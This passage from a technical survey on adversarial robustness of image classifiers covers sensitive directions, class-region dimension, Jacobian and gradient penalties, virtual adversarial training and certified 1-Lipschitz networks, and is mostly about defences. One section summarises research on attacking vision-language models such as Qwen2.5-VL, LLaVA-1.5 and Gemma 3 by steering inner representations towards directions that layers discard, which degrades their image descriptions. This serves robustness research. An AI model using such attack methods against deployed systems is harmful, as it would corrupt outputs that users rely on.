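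Larger networks showed the same loss of robustness when a penalty concentrated the weights in fewer neurons. These are the results for two pretrained transformers, under perturbations of up to 2/255:

| Network and dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | none | 92.0% | 38.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | strongest | 82.9% | 11.1% |
| Swin, house numbers | none | 88.9% | 38.4% |
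| Swin, house numbers | strongest | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin result is the clearer of the two because clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but the compressible ones still did worse than the others.

Concentration also helps to explain universal perturbations. Scaling up all of a network's weights made it more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones, while concentrating the weights made it more vulnerable to both. A weight matrix has the same dominant direction for every image, so one perturbation can exploit it on all of them. Dominant directions match universal perturbations less closely in deep networks, because a direction that one layer amplifies matters only if later layers pass it on. Concentration also varies. For example, attacks on the unpenalised CIFAR-10 network spread over at least 20 directions.

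The number of sensitive directions is a poor measure of vulnerability by itself. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) used the Jacobian to estimate the effective number of sensitive directions for networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. The estimate was about one for one design and about four for another. Changing up to three inputs caused errors above 30% in 25% of test cases for the first design and 95% for the second. The first design builds its output from a small set of fixed patterns, which limits the size of its errors.

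### Class regions that fill the image space

Salvatore and colleagues find very high dimensions where the other studies find low ones, because they measure a whole class region. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from images of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then compute the covariance matrix of the samples and summarise its eigenvalues λ by the participation ratio,

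(Σλ)² / Σλ².

This equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and d if they vary equally in all d directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. An alternative estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP the ratio was above 135,000, and a caption of meaningless letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

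Salvatore and colleagues argue that such large regions cause adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image. In a simple model, two random points in a D-dimensional unit cube have an expected squared distance of D/6. If a class region extends far enough in d of those dimensions, only the other D − d dimensions contribute to the distance, so the expected squared distance falls to about (D − d)/6. With ellipsoids of realistic size in CIFAR-10's image space, it fell from about 500 for low-dimensional regions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation in the usual test, so the model explains the trend better than it explains the tiny perturbations that fool real networks.

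Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to a ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks. It also varied widely between classes. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In one with 71.1%, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and samples from these three classes looked like the animals. Nearly all samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise. The squared distance from a random image to the region grew as dimension fell, from near zero for the highest dimensions to about 600 for the lowest.

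Three features of the test make the link hard to interpret:

- **Confidence.** The robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly. The 90% threshold therefore excludes most natural images from their regions, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. Some of the fall in dimension may come from this stricter standard.
- **Sampling.** If the region is close to the starting noise, the search stops almost at once and the samples keep the noise's spread, which fills every dimension. Short distances and high dimensions would then appear together whatever the shape of the rest of the region.
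- **Causation.** None of the networks was trained to have a lower dimension, so the smaller regions could be a result of robustness and not its cause.

### Why both findings can hold

The dimension of a class region is different from the number of sensitive directions at one image. A linear classifier is sensitive only along its weight vector, but each of its classes fills half of the space and extends in all d dimensions. The region is large because changes in the other d − 1 directions do not affect the classifier's output, however strange they make the image. Similarly, a network with a few sensitive directions at each image can have class regions with about 3,060 dimensions.

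Making a network less sensitive in a direction lets its class regions extend farther along it, so suppressing sensitivity cannot by itself reduce a region to the 10 or 20 dimensions of natural images. The network would also have to lose confidence as an image moves far from natural images, while staying confident under small changes. The robust networks are only a little closer to this, since the main directions in which their samples vary match those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

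### Directions that inner layers discard

A network may be vulnerable along directions with small singular values as well as large ones. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) examined the bottom singular directions of weight matrices in inner layers, along which a layer passes on almost nothing. They studied three models that answer questions about pictures: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

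Alignment with a layer's bottom ten singular directions was measured as the average share of a representation's squared length that lies along them. An existing attack not designed to target these directions increased this share in feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but not in attention layers. Alignment with the top ten directions stayed the same or fell. In tests on Qwen2.5-VL, steering representations towards the bottom directions damaged the model's image descriptions far more than steering them towards the top ones.

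This is compatible with the importance of large singular values, because the two concern different steps in the network. A layer discards changes along its bottom directions, so those changes do no harm in themselves. The harm comes when earlier layers amplify a small change to the image into a large change in the representation, moving information about the image into directions that the next layer discards. The network as a whole is still highly sensitive to the input direction responsible.

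The comparison between models is weaker evidence. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 25% of the layers tested in Qwen2.5-VL, 28% in LLaVA-1.5 and 12% in Gemma 3. As Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues expected, exploiting the directions with the smallest singular values improved on existing attacks least for Gemma 3. But three models are too few to establish a relationship between the share of layers with such small singular values and the size of the improvement.

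### Networks that have learned nothing

Networks with random weights are vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though they have learned nothing about the classes and their sensitive directions therefore cannot carry useful information. Earlier proofs covered fully connected networks, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended them to convolutional networks.

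The argument is simplest for networks whose output changes sign when the input does. Rotating the input does not change how likely a random network is to give either answer. Of all the rotated versions of an image, exactly half get each answer, because every version has an opposite with the other answer. In high dimensions, any half of the rotated versions comes close to almost all the others, so the original image is very likely to have a near neighbour with the other answer. For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, Daniely's theorem gives at least a 95% chance of an adversarial perturbation of at most about 20% of the image's length.

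Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that much shorter perturbations exist, and that one gradient step finds them with at least 95% probability. For an image x with N values, most of them not close to zero, the perturbation's length is a constant times ‖x‖/√N. The core of the proof takes three steps:

1. The output of a random network is probably no larger than some constant a, while its gradient probably has a length of at least C.
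2. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so it remains at least 2C/3 long.
3. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3, or 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign.

The constants a and C don't grow with image size, but the image's norm grows as √N, so the perturbation gets smaller relative to the image.

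Daniely and Mehalel also prove that all the singular values of each convolutional layer probably lie between two fixed positive constants. No direction dominates any layer, so vulnerability does not require the concentration that Barsbey and colleagues study, although that concentration can worsen it. The gradient of the network's single output is enough to provide a sensitive direction at each image.

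Both theorems require many values at each image position. A colour photograph has three, so the theorems do not directly cover a standard network that reads raw pixels. The 2026 theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, layers that narrow by a constant factor, and a smooth activation function. Neither theorem covers trained networks, where training may have moved the boundary away from the images. Both theorems still show that a network can be vulnerable without relying on any useful but fragile pattern.

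### The price of suppressing a useful direction

A network may therefore be able to lose some of its sensitivity without performing worse. Sensitivity that carries information about the class is harder to remove. Suppose two classes differ in a bold pattern that identifies the class 90% of the time and that no allowed perturbation can change. They also differ along one faint direction, where one class is centred on +0.3 and the other on −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

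A classifier that uses only the faint direction gets 99.9% of clean images right. An attacker who can move images by 0.5 pushes most of them across zero, and accuracy falls to about 2%. A classifier that ignores the faint direction gets 90% right with or without the attack. Suppressing this sensitive direction therefore makes the classifier much more robust but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. Better training cannot recover that accuracy unless the images contain some other reliable difference between the classes.

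Real images may well contain such differences, since people recognise the images without relying on faint stripes. Training on generated images has already recovered some of the clean accuracy that is usually lost in adversarial training. Directions like the faint one could explain some of the remaining loss, but so could the limits of data, network size and training.

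## Training penalties aimed at the most sensitive direction

Training on weak noise penalises a network's average sensitivity, but far too lightly to stop an attacker. Penalising sensitivity in the direction in which a small change to the image alters the output most should be more effective. That direction differs from image to image and shifts as the network learns, so the algorithm has to find it again for every image at every training step.

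### Power iteration

The Jacobian J turns a small input step v into an output change Jv, and its transpose Jᵀ turns an output vector back into an input vector. Applying both in turn multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. Power iteration repeats the operation

v ← JᵀJv

and rescales v to length 1 each time. The component along the top singular vector grows fastest, so v swings towards it.

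Suppose J is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and v starts halfway between the two singular directions, at (1, 1)/√2. One step of power iteration multiplies the first component by 9 and the second by 1, and rescaling gives (0.994, 0.110). Moving the input one unit along this new v changes the output by 2.98, close to the maximum of 3. Moving it one unit in a random direction changes the output by a root-mean-square average of 2.24.

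The gain is much larger when there are many inputs. In the toy network with singular values of 9 and 1 and 3,070 further inputs that it ignores, a random unit step typically changes the output by 0.16. One step of power iteration removes the components along the ignored inputs, and the resulting unit step nearly always changes the output by close to 9. Power iteration converges more slowly when the two largest singular values are close, but then a step along either of their directions changes the output by almost the same amount.

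The algorithm doesn't need to compute the full Jacobian. It can estimate Jv by running the network on the image and on a copy shifted slightly along v, then dividing the difference in outputs by the size of the shift. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives Jᵀu for any output vector u in one backward pass. A power step therefore takes about one forward and one backward pass, whereas computing the full Jacobian of a thousand-class network would take a thousand backward passes.

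### Penalising the gradient of the loss

The simplest penalty needs no iteration. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training can minimise

L(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓL(x)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Against attacks with a limited ℓ2 norm, the penalty uses the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Against ℓ∞ attacks it uses the ℓ1 norm, because an attacker who gives every pixel's change the most harmful sign makes all the effects add up.

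To update the weights, the algorithm must normally differentiate through this gradient, which is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid this by taking a step of length h = 0.01 along the normalised gradient d and penalising

((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)².

On CIFAR-10 this was about 50% faster than the exact method. Training an ImageNet ResNet-50 this way took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training.

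They tested 1,000 images with four attacks, one of which used no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 version of the penalty:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
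| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The stronger penalty raises accuracy at 8/255 from 1.1% to 41.3% and takes less than half as long as adversarial training. The 41.3% is still 12.7 points below the accuracy of the network trained against attacks of that size. The penalised network's higher clean accuracy doesn't make up for this gap, because the network trained against weaker attacks of 2/255 is more accurate on all three measures.

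On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman used the ℓ2 version of the penalty and counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. The penalty raised accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2%, but accuracy at 8/255 was only 4.1%. In the ℓ2 norm, the most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network withstood perturbations of length 0.81 on average, slightly more than the 0.74 of the best adversarially trained network. That comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarially trained networks had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network's clean accuracy was also four points lower.

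Confident predictions weaken the gradient penalty even more than they weaken the noise penalty. With two classes, the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient is (1 − p)²‖∇g‖², where p is the probability of the correct class and g is the gap between the two scores. At 99% confidence, (1 − p)² is 0.0001, about a hundredth of p(1 − p), the corresponding factor in the noise penalty.

There is a further problem with more than two classes. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where p is now the list of predicted probabilities and y is the target, with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It is computed by a single backward pass from p − y, an output vector that the loss fixes in advance. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) argues that this gradient is generally a poor approximation to the top singular vector.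 It gives this as the reason gradient penalties, and adversarial training with one-step attacks, protect too little against attacks that take many steps.

### Penalising the Jacobian

A penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, λF², has the same form as the term that weak noise adds to squared loss, but designers can choose λ freely. The usual estimate of F² comes from Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019). It uses one backward pass from a random unit output vector u to compute Jᵀu, whose squared length multiplied by the number of outputs equals F² on average.

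The estimate from a single draw of u can be far from F². In the cat-and-dog network, F² is 82. A draw along the cat score alone gives exactly 82, but a draw along the difference between the scores gives 162, and one along their sum gives 2. These errors average out over many training steps.

Roth and colleagues expect a penalty on the Frobenius norm to work less well than one on the spectral norm, because the worst direction contributes only one term to the sum that makes up F². They did not test this. The difference may be modest for ten-class networks, since S² is at least a tenth of F², but with a thousand classes the other directions could make up most of the sum.

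A variant that needs less computation sums the squared Frobenius norms of each layer's Jacobian, which the forward pass already provides. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) compared this penalty with four other regularisers and with no regulariser in 960 training runs. On the noisier half of the tests, average accuracy was 75.2% with the penalty and 74.4% with no regulariser. Those tests included corrupted labels and inputs but no attacks, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

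The spectral penalty, (λ/2)S², acts on the worst direction alone. Roth and colleagues find the top singular vector v by power iteration and then penalise

(λ/2)‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖²,

which equals (λε²/2)S² wherever the network is linear between the two points. With ten power steps, this costs as much as adversarial training with a ten-step attack.

The strength of the penalty was set so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network had 93.5% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 84.6% with the spectral penalty and 83.6% with adversarial training. For a WideResNet-28-10, the figures were 96.3%, 91.3% and 91.8%. The penalised and adversarially trained networks were equally robust at every attack strength tested. A penalty on the spectral norms of the individual weight matrices lowered the small network's clean accuracy to 81.5% but hardly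 made it more robust. The product of those norms is an upper bound on sensitivity across the whole input space, and it can be far larger than the sensitivity near real images.

These are the best results for any penalty in this group, but the attacks took only ten steps. Roth and colleagues report that their conclusions held with more steps. They trained against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.75, and their networks standardise each image before classifying it. If the 1.75 refers to standardised values, the norm is only about a quarter as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which would help explain how the large network kept 91.8% clean accuracy.

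The direction that moves the scores most isn't always the one that changes the label. Suppose the cat-and-dog network had the Jacobian rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its singular values would still be 9 and 1, but a step along the top singular vector would raise both scores equally and leave the prediction unchanged. The spectral penalty would therefore reduce sensitivity in a harmless direction. The loss gradient would point in the direction that changes the label, because with two classes the entries of p − y are always equal and opposite, so the gradient follows the difference between the scores.

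### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure changes in the predicted probabilities, which stay the same when all the scores rise together. Their penalty is

max D(p(x), p(x + r)) over all r with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images.

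D is smallest when the two distributions are the same, so its gradient at r = 0 is zero and the search for the worst r uses second derivatives. For small r, D is about ½rᵀ(JᵀHJ)r, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores. The worst r lies along the top eigenvector of JᵀHJ. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by starting from a random direction, taking a tiny step, computing the gradient of D there and rescaling that gradient. With K power steps, each weight update takes K + 2 rounds of backpropagation, so training with one power step takes about three times as much computation as usual.

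The same matrix appears in the noise penalty for classifiers. Random perturbations of length ε add a penalty of ε²/(2d) times the sum of its eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training adds ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so at most nine eigenvalues are nonzero, and the virtual adversarial penalty is between 341 and 3,072 times as large for the same small perturbation length.

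Miyato and colleagues compared random and virtual adversarial perturbations by also running their method with no power steps, which leaves the perturbation random. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.67% with neither penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with virtual adversarial ones. The difference was greater when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones. With 100 labelled MNIST images, the errors were 6.81% and 1.36% respectively.

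Random perturbations also make training noisier, which could have explained their weaker results. Miyato and colleagues tested this on MNIST by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations per update and giving the random penalty its best weight, seven times the usual one. It still did worse than the penalty aimed at the most sensitive direction. The direction of the perturbation therefore seems to matter as well as the strength of the penalty, although the perturbations had length 2, which is too long for the small-step formulas to be exact.

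One power step was enough in the CIFAR-10 test with 4,000 labels, where a larger network had errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four steps. This suggests that the largest eigenvalue is far above the next. The result need not contradict Roth and colleagues, who object to a single backward pass from an output vector fixed by the loss, because a full power step starts with the network's response to a perturbation. The two groups also measured different things. Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted lower test error and checked robustness only against virtual adversarial perturbations, so their experiments don't show how the networks would fare against attacks aimed at the label.

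### Adversarial training as a Jacobian penalty

Roth and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adversarial training is itself a penalty on the Jacobian. The proof uses networks built from ReLUs, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. In the ℓ2 case, the argument runs as follows:

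1. If every allowed perturbation δ stays inside one region, the output changes by exactly Jδ.
2. Suppose the attack tries to make this change as long as possible. The gradient of its length with respect to δ points along JᵀJδ.
3. If the attack takes very large steps and then shrinks the perturbation back to length ε, the previous δ no longer contributes. Each update replaces δ with JᵀJδ, rescaled to length ε, which is power iteration.
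4. The attack therefore ends along the top singular vector and changes the output by εS. Training against it adds a multiple of εS to the loss.

The theorem also covers perturbations measured in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, with S replaced by the corresponding operator norm, the largest output change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. For ℓ∞ perturbations, this norm is easy to compute only when the output change is measured by its largest absolute entry. When the output change is measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient for all large matrices. In those cases, the attack and the penalty may each miss the worst direction.

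Ordinary adversarial training differs from these conditions in two ways. It usually maximises cross-entropy loss instead of the length of the output change, and its perturbations cross many linear regions. Roth and colleagues measured how much the second difference matters. In networks trained adversarially or with the spectral penalty, the linear approximation stayed accurate up to the perturbation size used in training, even along the direction of an attack. In an ordinary network, it became inaccurate at much smaller perturbations, and the largest singular value grew with distance from the image. The equivalence is therefore a good approximation for networks that training has already made nearly linear around the images, but a poor one for ordinary networks.

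### From one point to a whole ball

A penalty computed at the image itself can miss a steep slope nearby. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 and the lead stays constant for a distance of 0.5 in some direction, then falls by 50 for each further unit. The gradient at the image is zero, so a gradient penalty has no effect. But the label changes at a distance of 0.52, and an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move the image as far as 1.74. An attack that starts from a random point and takes many steps may find the slope, and adversarial training can then correct it.

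Finlay and Oberman give a condition that accounts for this. Let m be the lead of the correct class, G the size of the lead's gradient in the norm that matches the attack, and ω(ε) the largest error that the linear approximation can make within a distance ε. No perturbation of size ε changes the label if

(m − ω(ε))/G ≥ ε.

For example, if m = 0.6 and G = 5, the gradient alone suggests that the image is safe up to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.12, or about 31/255. But if the linear approximation can be wrong by 0.5 within 8/255, the left side falls to 0.02, or about 5/255, so the condition no longer guarantees safety at 8/255.

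Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. The estimate was sometimes too low. For their most strongly penalised CIFAR-10 network, the condition implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks raised it to 58.7%. They acknowledge that the condition with estimated ω fails on some images and call it a heuristic.

Curvature regularisation tries to reduce ω itself. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues penalise the change in the loss gradient over a short step:

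‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²,

where z is a unit vector taken from the loss gradient and h is the length of the step. If the loss is linear along this step, the penalty is zero. Each update needs two input gradients, and the algorithm has to differentiate through them to adjust the weights. The penalty controls curvature along one direction and over one distance, so the network can still bend sharply elsewhere. It also leaves steep linear slopes alone, which means that a network could have no curvature at all and still be easy to attack.

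Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference method also penalises some curvature, because curvature affects the change in loss over a step of length h. Their step is only 0.01 long, while an 8/255 attack can be 174 times as long, but both their penalty and adversarial training substantially lowered the estimated ω. The spectral penalty of Roth and colleagues measures how much the network's output changes over the full length ε, which may be why it matched adversarial training when the gradient penalty did not.

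### Two recent penalties

Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the influence of the most influential pixel value. They write the Jacobian with one row per input value and one column per class, and its two-to-infinity norm is the ℓ2 length of the longest row. In the original cat-and-dog network, both rows have length √41, so this norm is about 6.4, compared with a spectral norm of 9.

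Power iteration adapted to this norm is unreliable. Tsyganov and colleagues show that, for a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it converges to 1 instead of 2 with a probability of about 29.5%. They instead estimate the squared length of every row by multiplying the matrix and its transpose by random vectors of +1s and −1s, then compute the exact length of the row that appears longest. They used four random vectors in training, so the penalty may often act on an influential pixel value that is not the most influential one.

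They trained a WideResNet-16-10 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and tested it with a two-step attack limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 2/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 11.7% with no penalty, 13.3% with a Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the new penalty. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 20.2% with no penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius penalty and 23.4% with the new penalty.

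These gains are small, and the attack was very weak, with two steps and a quarter of the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. Tsyganov and colleagues did not compare their penalty with adversarial training. The two-to-infinity norm also corresponds to a different worst-case attack. It limits the damage from perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm, which are most effective when they change a single pixel value, whereas an ℓ∞ attack changes all pixel values together.

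*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids computing gradients with respect to the image. For a given input, a ReLU layer acts like the matrix I − vvᵀ, where the unit vector v points along the values that the ReLU removes. For example, a ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), so v is (0, 1). Replacing every ReLU with such a matrix splits the network into a fixed linear map and a correction that depends on the input. The correction responds to no more input directions than the network has ReLU layers.

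These directions come from multiplying the removed values back through the earlier weight matrices. Multiplying the same values forward through the later layers gives matching output vectors. The penalty scales each output vector by a random number between −1 and 1, adds it to the scores, and measures the cross-entropy loss against the label the network had predicted.

Johnson and Rim tested the method on MNIST, using a network with 784 inputs and seven such directions. AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 10% of the image's ℓ2 length, changed 28.0% of the ordinary network's correct predictions. When they removed the part of each perturbation along the seven directions, the rate fell to 9.2%. Removing the part along seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.4%.

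The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after training. Perturbation sizes are shares of the image's ℓ2 length, which is about 9.2 on average.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Low-rank penalty | 3-step adversarial training | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 7.5% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
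| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their penalty matches adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2%, a range that hardly tests a defence because the ordinary network also keeps 98.6% accuracy there. For larger perturbations the penalty clearly helps, though less than adversarial training does. The difference is wider under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.15, half the usual MNIST limit, where the penalised network scored 12.6% and the one trained with 40-step attacks scored 47.8%.

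### Whether the sensitivity moves elsewhere

When the spectral penalty lowers the largest singular value, an attacker might still exploit the direction with the second largest. If the two largest are 3 and 2, the penalty acts on the first until it falls to 2, which improves the worst case by only a third. The penalty then acts on whichever direction is currently worse, so further progress requires lowering both. Sensitivity at the image cannot shift to another direction for long, because power iteration finds the new top direction at the next training step.

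Measurements support this. Roth and colleagues computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Both adversarial training and the spectral penalty lowered the singular values in general, not just the largest. Tsyganov and colleagues report the ratio F²/S², which would rise if only the top singular value fell. On Tiny ImageNet it was 30.9 without a penalty, with a spread of 4.3 between runs, and 28.2 with the spectral penalty. The ratio showed no sign of rising, although their spectral penalty had no measurable effect on robustness.

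Sensitivity that the penalty doesn't measure is a greater concern. In Johnson and Rim's experiment, training made the penalised output vectors about a hundred times shorter. AutoAttack, with perturbations 10% of the image's length, still lowered the network's accuracy by 11 points, compared with 28 for the ordinary network. Some of the remaining sensitivity probably comes from the fixed linear map, which the penalty leaves out. Johnson and Rim assume that the correction dominates this map. The rest may come from perturbations that cross into other linear regions, where the seven directions computed at the clean image no longer describe the network.

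### Strong attacks and cost

Gradient penalties have a poor reputation because several earlier defences produced small gradients without robustness. This can happen through gradient masking or through scale. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten shrinks both its Jacobian and the gaps between scores by a factor of ten, so the decision boundary doesn't move. Cross-entropy loss discourages such scaling, since small gaps mean low confidence.

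Finlay and Oberman guarded against masking by including attacks that don't rely on local gradients. On most images, the standard multi-step gradient attack still found the smallest perturbation, which suggests that their penalty had not merely hidden the gradients. On a significant share, one of the other attacks found a smaller one, so a test with the gradient attack alone would have overstated the robustness. Johnson and Rim checked for masking by testing their network on perturbations made for other networks. At 7.5% of the image's length, their network kept 97.3% accuracy against perturbations made for a second penalised network, 98.5% against those made for an ordinary one, and 94.9% against direct attacks. If the penalty had mainly hidden the gradients, the perturbations made for other networks could have lowered accuracy more than the direct attacks did.

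None of the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet experiments with these penalties used AutoAttack. The gradient penalty reached 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 under older attacks, which is already below the 44.0% that RobustBench lists for its earliest adversarially trained network, though the two networks have different designs. The spectral penalty is more promising because it appeared to match adversarial training, but that result needs to be tested with stronger attacks.

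Shorter training time is the better argument for some of these methods. The gradient penalty took 5.2 hours, compared with 12.1 for seven-step adversarial training. Johnson and Rim's penalty took 12.7 seconds per pass through the MNIST training images, compared with 110.5 for 40-step adversarial training. The three-step version took an estimated 13.4 seconds and was more robust than their penalty at all but the smallest perturbations. They acknowledge that single-step adversarial training is faster still. The spectral penalty saves no computation, because each power step requires as much as a step of the attack it replaces.

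## Networks built to limit sensitivity in every direction

A penalty lowers a network's sensitivity at the images where training measures it, but the network can still be sensitive elsewhere. The alternative is to restrict the layers so that moving the input by any distance, in any direction and from any starting point, moves the output by at most that distance. Researchers call such a network 1-Lipschitz. One run gives both a prediction and a certified radius, without noise or a search for the worst direction.

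### From layers to a certificate

Suppose two layers g and h are each 1-Lipschitz. If two inputs are a distance r apart, g's outputs for them are at most r apart. Layer h then cannot move them farther apart, so the combination is also 1-Lipschitz. The argument extends to any number of layers. In general, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

When the image moves by r, the whole list of scores therefore moves by at most r. An attacker does best by lowering the top score by r/√2 and raising the runner-up by the same amount, which uses up the full length r and closes the gap between them by √2r. The prediction cannot change while √2r is less than the gap, so the certified radius is

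R = (top score − runner-up) / √2.

For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a radius of 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. If the network's constant is L instead of 1, the radius is also divided by L.

A large gap guarantees little if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24.

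### Why the layers are orthogonal

An ordinary network usually has a finite Lipschitz constant too, but *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with only two layers. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the simplest upper bound, which is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. (Measuring slopes at sample images gives only a lower bound, which cannot support a certificate.)

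The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far too large a bound, because it assumes that the direction each layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer doubles the first input value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, although together they leave every input unchanged. With ten such pairs, the bound exceeds a million while the true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

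Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1. They only rotate or reflect their inputs, without stretching or shrinking any direction, so the product of their norms exactly equals the norm of their product. Dividing an ordinary matrix by its spectral norm would also give a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would shrink most directions. If each of 32 layers shrank the difference between two classes by 10%, about 3% of it would be left, and the certified radius would shrink with it.

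The activations can lose the signal as well. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero, so small changes to those values don't affect its output. MinMax keeps both values in each pair, returning the larger and then the smaller. Taking absolute values also preserves the size of small changes, except where a value is zero.

Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep the weights orthogonal during training. A penalty on departures from orthogonality keeps the weights nearly orthogonal but gives no exact bound. A formula that converts free parameters into an orthogonal matrix is exact, but training has to evaluate it and differentiate through it at every step. The third way is to use an optimiser that moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

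### LipNeXt

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) produced the first useful certificates of this kind on ImageNet, with a network called LiResNet, but larger versions of such networks brought little further gain. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the third approach to two billion parameters.

Their optimiser multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation. Computing a rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is slow. For a small step A, the first few terms of its series, I + A + ½A², are a close approximation. In two dimensions, using this approximation for a turn of 0.03 radians stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over thousands of steps, so after each pass through the training data the algorithm replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Leaving out this correction lowered certified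 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3% at a radius of 36/255.

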